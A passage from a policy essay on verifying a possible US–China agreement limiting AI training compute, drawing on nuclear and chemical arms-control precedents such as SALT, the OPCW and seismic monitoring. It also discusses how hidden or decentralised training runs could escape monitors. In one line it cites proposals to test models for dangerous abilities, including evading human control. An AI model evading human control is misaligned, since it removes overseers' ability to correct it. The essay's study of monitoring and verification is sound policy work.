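Most of these proposals leave out ordinary computer hardware. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify AI agreements, covers specialised AI chips but not consumer graphics cards or general-purpose processors, and leaves open whether those could be used for violations. Pluralis, a company that develops decentralised training, has trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model on more than 1,700 consumer graphics cards over the internet. That model is small, but Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, once ran fast enough to perform about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, twice the European threshold. Baker and colleagues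 concede that very decentralised training on consumer devices would undermine both attestation and outside sensors. Whistleblowing might still work, since so many people would be involved.

The table rates how well each method would cope with these changes. The ratings rest partly on the 2026 tests but mostly on argument.

| Method | Many sites | Training mixed with inference | Smaller clusters | Ordinary hardware |
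|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip inventory | Survives | Survives | Weakened | Fails |
| Satellites | Weakened | Survives | Fails | Fails |
| Attestation | Survives | Survives | Survives | Fails |
| Network limits | Fails | Weakened | Fails | Fails |
| Power sensors | Weakened | Weakened | Weakened | Fails |
| Partial re-running | Survives | Survives | Weakened | Fails |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Survives | Survives | Weakened | May survive |

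In the table, "survives" means only that the change does not remove the basis of the method. Attestation does well because a signed record would show what a chip did however a developer organised the training, but it still needs chips that are secure enough.

Scher and Thiergart expected re-running, secure processors and inspectors who can read code to remain useful, with some changes, even if developers abandoned today's kind of language model. Governments could introduce network limits and power signatures sooner, but these are more closely tied to current models and may become outdated first.

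## What the precedents recommend for AI verification, and where the comparison fails

Chip inventories and power sensors are useful only once governments have agreed on something to check. By the end of November 2026, the United States and China were discussing AI at the highest level but had not announced any limit on it. The history of arms control suggests five things they could do if they wanted a limit, though none fits AI perfectly.

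### What Washington and Beijing agreed in autumn 2026

The AI talks grew out of the May 2026 summit in Beijing, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI Safety Dialog*. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in New York that the two governments alert each other to serious AI incidents. The proposal left out chip export controls, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington later that week, both sides said they would set up a channel for such incidents and hold a dialogue on AI in November, according to Wu (2026) in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*.

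Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later it was still unclear who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that they favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day he spoke against global AI rules, while Xi called for coordination on safety.

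Bessent later said Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how this would work, as Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Outsiders could hardly check compliance, because a missile launch looks the same whether a person or a program gave the order.

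Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, describes the September measures as confidence-building rather than arms control. They are voluntary steps to make rivals more transparent to each other, and they set no limits and include no verification.

### A hypothetical agreement

Daley bases his argument on an imaginary US–China agreement that goes considerably further. With the American threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP filled in, it would work roughly like this:

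1. Each government declares in advance any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP on the AI chips the agreement covers. Undeclared runs of that size are forbidden.
2. Developers, cloud companies and operators of large clusters keep tamper-evident records of how they use their chips.
3. A jointly governed technical secretariat compares these records with chip inventories and other monitoring.
4. If the evidence does not match, the secretariat asks for managed access to the site.

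The agreement gives each side warning of what the other is doing, and both can continue developing AI. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a much stricter agreement, in which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict dangerous research and the scale of training.

The five lessons would each add something to the milder version.

| Lesson | Where it comes from | What it would add |
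|---|---|---|
| Limit a capability while its tests are still visible | MIRV flight tests, 1968–70 | Training stops if a model reaches a set level of skill at AI research |
| Count by type | SALT II | Data centres and models count at their greatest capability |
| Combine a ban by purpose with a list | Chemical Weapons Convention | A general prohibition, with thresholds and chips in an annex |
| Fix review dates and create a technical body | Treaty commissions and the OPCW | The threshold falls every six months unless both sides object |
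| Hold joint trials first | Seismic monitoring | Both sides test the monitoring equipment before signing |

### Stopping before a new capability arrives

Washington and Beijing would have to limit an ability that AI models do not yet fully have in order to act as early as the superpowers could have acted on MIRVs in 1969. Baker imagines a rule that stops training once a model's hacking skills reach a set level on an objective test. Another candidate is the ability to automate AI research. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" such research through international coordination, according to the Institute for Progress, an American think tank.

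Under the hypothetical agreement, developers would pause each declared run at agreed points and let the secretariat test the model. But a secret run would escape these tests, and a cheater may need only one such run. By contrast, Kissinger supposed that a state might need 45 flight tests to develop a weapon. If monitors had a 10 percent chance of noticing each test, they would have a 99 percent chance (1 − 0.9⁴⁵) of noticing at least one.

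In the earlier example of a 290-day training run on 10,000 chips, nine monthly checks, each with the same 10 percent chance of detecting the run, would give a 61 percent chance of detecting it overall. On 100,000 chips, the run could finish between checks. Daley points out that if monitors discover a run only after someone has trained and copied the model, they have "information, not a warning". He recommends monitoring during training, a quick procedure for challenges, and penalties that range from closer inspections to loss of market access.

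The timing of a limit also affects which government objects to it. Before anyone reaches the limit, the leader has more to lose, because it would have to stop there while its rival caught up. Once the leader has passed it, the limit holds back only the rival. The Soviet Union was in roughly the rival's position when the United States offered a test ban in 1970.

### Counting data centres and models at their maximum

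A type rule like SALT II's could treat every large data centre as a training site. At the chip speed used above, a centre with 100,000 chips could do about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP of training a year. If it used 90 percent of that capacity to answer customers' questions, only 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP would be left for training, but the rule would still count the full amount. Inspectors would not need to distinguish training from inference, which reinforcement learning has made difficult.

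For AI models, the rule would give every version of a model the highest score that any version had achieved, including scores achieved with long reasoning or tools. A developer could not avoid the rule by submitting a version that answers immediately.

Overcounting does more harm for AI than it did for missiles, because missiles have no civilian customers. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that AI is a general-purpose technology and too different from nuclear technology for the analogy to guide policy. A type rule would cover much ordinary commercial computing. If the agreement only required declarations, this would mainly add paperwork, but a ceiling on total compute would force companies to give up capacity they use for harmless work.

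Type rules also depend on tests that reveal what a system can do. Missile designers had to fly their missiles to trust them, but an AI developer can leave a dangerous ability untested. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) notes that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that experts can check independently, and finds no equivalent method for detecting harmful outcomes from AI in advance.

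START I partly addressed undertesting by assigning new missiles a minimum number of warheads based on their throw-weight. An AI agreement could likewise assign each model a minimum score based on its training compute. By the formula of Ho and colleagues, a model with ten times the compute of a tested model from the same family would count as 0.39 points more capable. This minimum would be too low for models like GPT-5, which improved mainly in ways other than increased training compute.

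Negotiators would also have to decide when a fine-tuned or distilled model counts as a new type. The United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on whether the SS-25 was a new missile. Panda and his co-author James McKeon, who both come from the nuclear field, tell AI researchers that definitions and mechanics are "really annoying (and critical)".

### A prohibition by purpose and a technical annex

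The Chemical Weapons Convention's general purpose criterion covers even unlisted poisons. A comparable article in the AI agreement could forbid both sides from developing AI for designing weapons of mass destruction, however little compute it used. An annex would hold the details that change quickly, such as the compute threshold, the chips covered and the kinds of later training that count towards the threshold.

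Purpose is harder to judge for AI than for chemicals. A tonne of sarin is far more than anyone needs to test gas masks, so the quantity alone is evidence of intent. No comparable measure shows the intent behind a large model, and the capabilities used to repair software can also be used to attack it. The article would give a government grounds for an accusation but little warning, so it would probably be most useful after someone had caused harm or a whistleblower had produced documents.

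The annex would also have to change much faster than the Convention's schedules. The 2018 proposal to list Novichoks took about 20 months to come into force. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, it would fall roughly 20-fold in that time. An agreement between two countries would lack the Convention's two-thirds majority rule, so either country could block an update by doing nothing.

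### Reviews that lower the threshold by default

One solution is to update the threshold automatically. In the hypothetical agreement, it would fall by a factor of about 2.4 every six months, or roughly sixfold a year, unless both governments agreed to leave it unchanged.

| Time since signature | Threshold | Chips needed to reach it in 290 days |
|---|---|---|
| At signature | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10,000 |
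| 6 months | 4.1 × 10²⁵ | 4,100 |
| 12 months | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 1,700 |
| 18 months | 6.8 × 10²⁴ | 680 |
| 24 months | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 280 |

This reverses the incentive in the missile treaties' clauses on new weapons, which gave each side the right to discuss a weapon while the other deployed it. A government that refused to negotiate would get a stricter limit. But a government that disliked the lower limit could still withdraw, and each review would give it a convenient occasion. After two years the secretariat would also have to watch for clusters of 280 chips, which current methods could not detect well. The limit would therefore have to stop falling at the smallest run that inspectors could reliably find.

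The standing technical body would need to measure how fast efficiency is improving, because published estimates range from less than threefold to 60-fold a year. IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes a structure that could grow into such a body, with a coordinating group and subgroups that include technical officials, cybersecurity specialists and industry representatives.

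The technical body would need data as well as expertise. The OPCW's scientific advisers could not assess the Novichoks in 2011 partly because governments did not share what they knew about them. AI companies similarly keep much of their data on training compute private. The agreement would need to give the technical body a right to that data, at least for declared training runs.

### Joint trials before there is a treaty

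Seismologists from rival countries spent two decades testing a monitoring network before the comprehensive test ban existed. Baker finds a similar pattern elsewhere in nuclear arms control, where all the strongest verification systems followed weaker ones. International inspections began with research reactors and later covered all of a state's nuclear facilities. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before they accepted them for long-range ones.

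He therefore recommends starting with an incomplete verification system for AI, with legal powers that governments could later expand quickly, and researching ways to inspect AI chips without exposing their owners' secrets. He expects that, with these preparations, the main foreseeable problems would be no worse than those that nuclear negotiators managed. This conclusion applies only to training on large numbers of specialised chips, and Baker wrote it in 2023, before several of the changes that now make such training harder to monitor. He also thought states would be less willing to pay for verification of AI than of nuclear weapons.

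Panda and McKeon likewise advise preparing the technical work now, even if a political opportunity seems unlikely, and propose an exchange of verification experts. The Institute for Progress wants the United States to use its dialogue with China to prepare verification measures in case they are needed. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests starting with shared approaches to testing models for dangerous abilities, such as discovering new pathogens or evading human control.

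Some Chinese researchers are also interested in verification. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University, Dong Ting favours tamper-evident records and cryptographic proofs that outsiders can check. Five days after the Shenzhen summit, a group of Chinese and Western researchers published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). The paper discusses verification through oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and considers how the two countries could develop tools that both trust. It acknowledges that the methods vary in maturity and need more testing.

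A first trial could take place in a third country. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* argues that countries without frontier AI companies make better hosts because they have no companies to favour and less use for a rival's secrets. It recommends Australia, which has 160 data centres and helped save the test ban in 1996. Negotiations had stalled because any one state could block the text, so Australia took it to the UN General Assembly. The article acknowledges that Beijing would be unlikely to see an American ally as neutral.

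In a trial, the host could run ordinary inference on a few thousand chips for a month and hide 20 training jobs in that workload. American and Chinese teams would look for the jobs with power sensors and network taps. Another team would use the same data to learn as much as it could about the data centre's customers and schedules. Both governments would then know how many jobs the equipment detected and how much the data revealed about customers and schedules. Six months later, they could repeat the trial with training spread over several sites.

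Such trials could also lead negotiators to choose the wrong thing to count. The teams might become very good at recognising large, synchronised training runs, and negotiators might then base the treaty on those runs just as developers abandoned them. Perry made a similar complaint about SALT I.

The usual reply is that trained people and tested methods outlast any particular design. The seismologists' experience supports this, because they could build each version of their network on what they had learned from the last. The IAEA also had well-established inspectors and accounting methods, but until 1991 it looked mainly at declared material. Experience therefore helps most if each trial includes some activity that the current equipment is likely to miss.

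### How better monitoring can make agreement harder

Daley's main argument is that three familiar problems of verification make one another worse. A government that fears spying restricts what inspectors can see, which leaves the other side uncertain. Opponents of the agreement use this uncertainty to demand more certainty, which requires more intrusive monitoring and so increases the fear of spying.

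Better technology can speed up this cycle. In the hypothetical agreement, the secretariat receives regular records of chip use. An analyst who combined them with satellite images, job advertisements and scientific publications might work out when a company would finish its next model. Future AI could extract even more from old records, so a cautious government would assume that anything it handed over would eventually expose sensitive information.

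Suppose China responds by withholding records of chip failures, which reveal how reliable its computers are. The secretariat can no longer account for 5 percent of China's declared capacity. At the chip speed used earlier, 5 percent of a million chips, or 50,000, could perform about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year, six times the threshold. American critics demand a sensor on every chip, and China refuses.

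Daley's remedy is "filterability", which means that the monitoring system should separate the answer to the compliance question from everything else, and the inspected country should be able to check what inspectors collected and kept. An article in Lawfare describes how cryptography could help by letting one country run agreed software on its private data and show the other only the result, with proof that it used the right software and data.

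Daley accepts that this would slow the cycle but not end it. Cryptography cannot control what intelligence agencies infer from other sources or determine how much risk a government should accept. To make unfounded doubts harder to exploit, he suggests that experts test claims about evasion under conditions agreed in advance, have others repeat the tests, and publish the range of uncertainty. Panda and McKeon similarly advise avoiding worst-case thinking.

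The Cold War record suggests that the cycle is not inevitable. New START's warhead covers and the X-ray device at the Soviet missile plant both improved monitoring and protected secrets. But inspectors used them to answer a narrow question about a physical object, while an AI inspector may have to establish what thousands of chips did over several months.

### Where the comparison fails

Panda also co-wrote a *Foreign Affairs* essay with Chris LaRoche about the trouble with comparing AI to nuclear weapons, but he thinks the comparison still offers some guidance in areas such as verification. Even so, he and McKeon complain that AI researchers often confuse two kinds of nuclear verification: the IAEA's checks that a country's civilian nuclear programme really is civilian, and arms control checks that states are keeping to limits they have agreed with each other.

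Krawec's *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* examines the IAEA's verification system in detail as a possible guide for AI. IAEA inspectors mostly deal with countries that have promised not to have nuclear weapons. The United States and China would both keep their advanced AI, so an agreement between them would be more like START, even if it borrowed the IAEA's method of keeping inventories.

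Fujimoto and Benz cite three differences between AI and nuclear weapons that Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison identified in 2023. Private companies lead AI development, whereas governments built nuclear weapons. AI is digital, while nuclear weapons are physical objects that need a large infrastructure. AI also advances rapidly, and negotiations are slow.

Private ownership is perhaps the easiest of these to deal with. Inspectors already visit private factories under the Chemical Weapons Convention, following rules that protect trade secrets. But chemical companies could give up nerve agents without losing their main business. An AI company's most valuable product may be the same model that worries governments, which would give the company a stronger reason to resist.

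Copying is a more serious problem. A country can destroy a missile silo in view of satellites, but it cannot prove that it has deleted every copy of a model. In this respect, existing models are more like the published formulas for Novichoks than like missiles. An agreement could therefore stop countries from training a dangerous model, but it could not reliably eliminate one that already exists.

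Delays as long as those in nuclear arms control would make a compute threshold useless. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty took 16 years to come into force, and the IAEA took six years after the Gulf War to approve stronger inspections. If the compute needed for a capability kept falling sixfold a year, it would fall almost 47,000-fold in six years. Much of the nuclear delay was political, though. Once Washington and Moscow wanted to settle their dispute over test yields, they went from joint experiments to an agreed protocol in two years. At the same sixfold rate, the compute needed would still fall 36-fold in that time, so Daley wants joint testing of AI monitoring to run in short cycles.

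The value of being first may be the hardest difference to negotiate around. The missile treaties rested partly on the belief that neither superpower could escape retaliation, so a small lead was worth little. If one country expects a lead in AI to become permanent, it has no reason to warn its rival about its next training run. Daley therefore thinks an agreement is most plausible when neither side can be sure that a temporary lead will last. Bessent said after the Shenzhen summit that American laboratories needed to keep their technological lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

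The Soviet Union deployed MIRVs only four years after the United States. A country whose AI was speeding up AI research might have better reason than Nixon had to expect its lead to last, but no arms control precedent can show whether it would be right.
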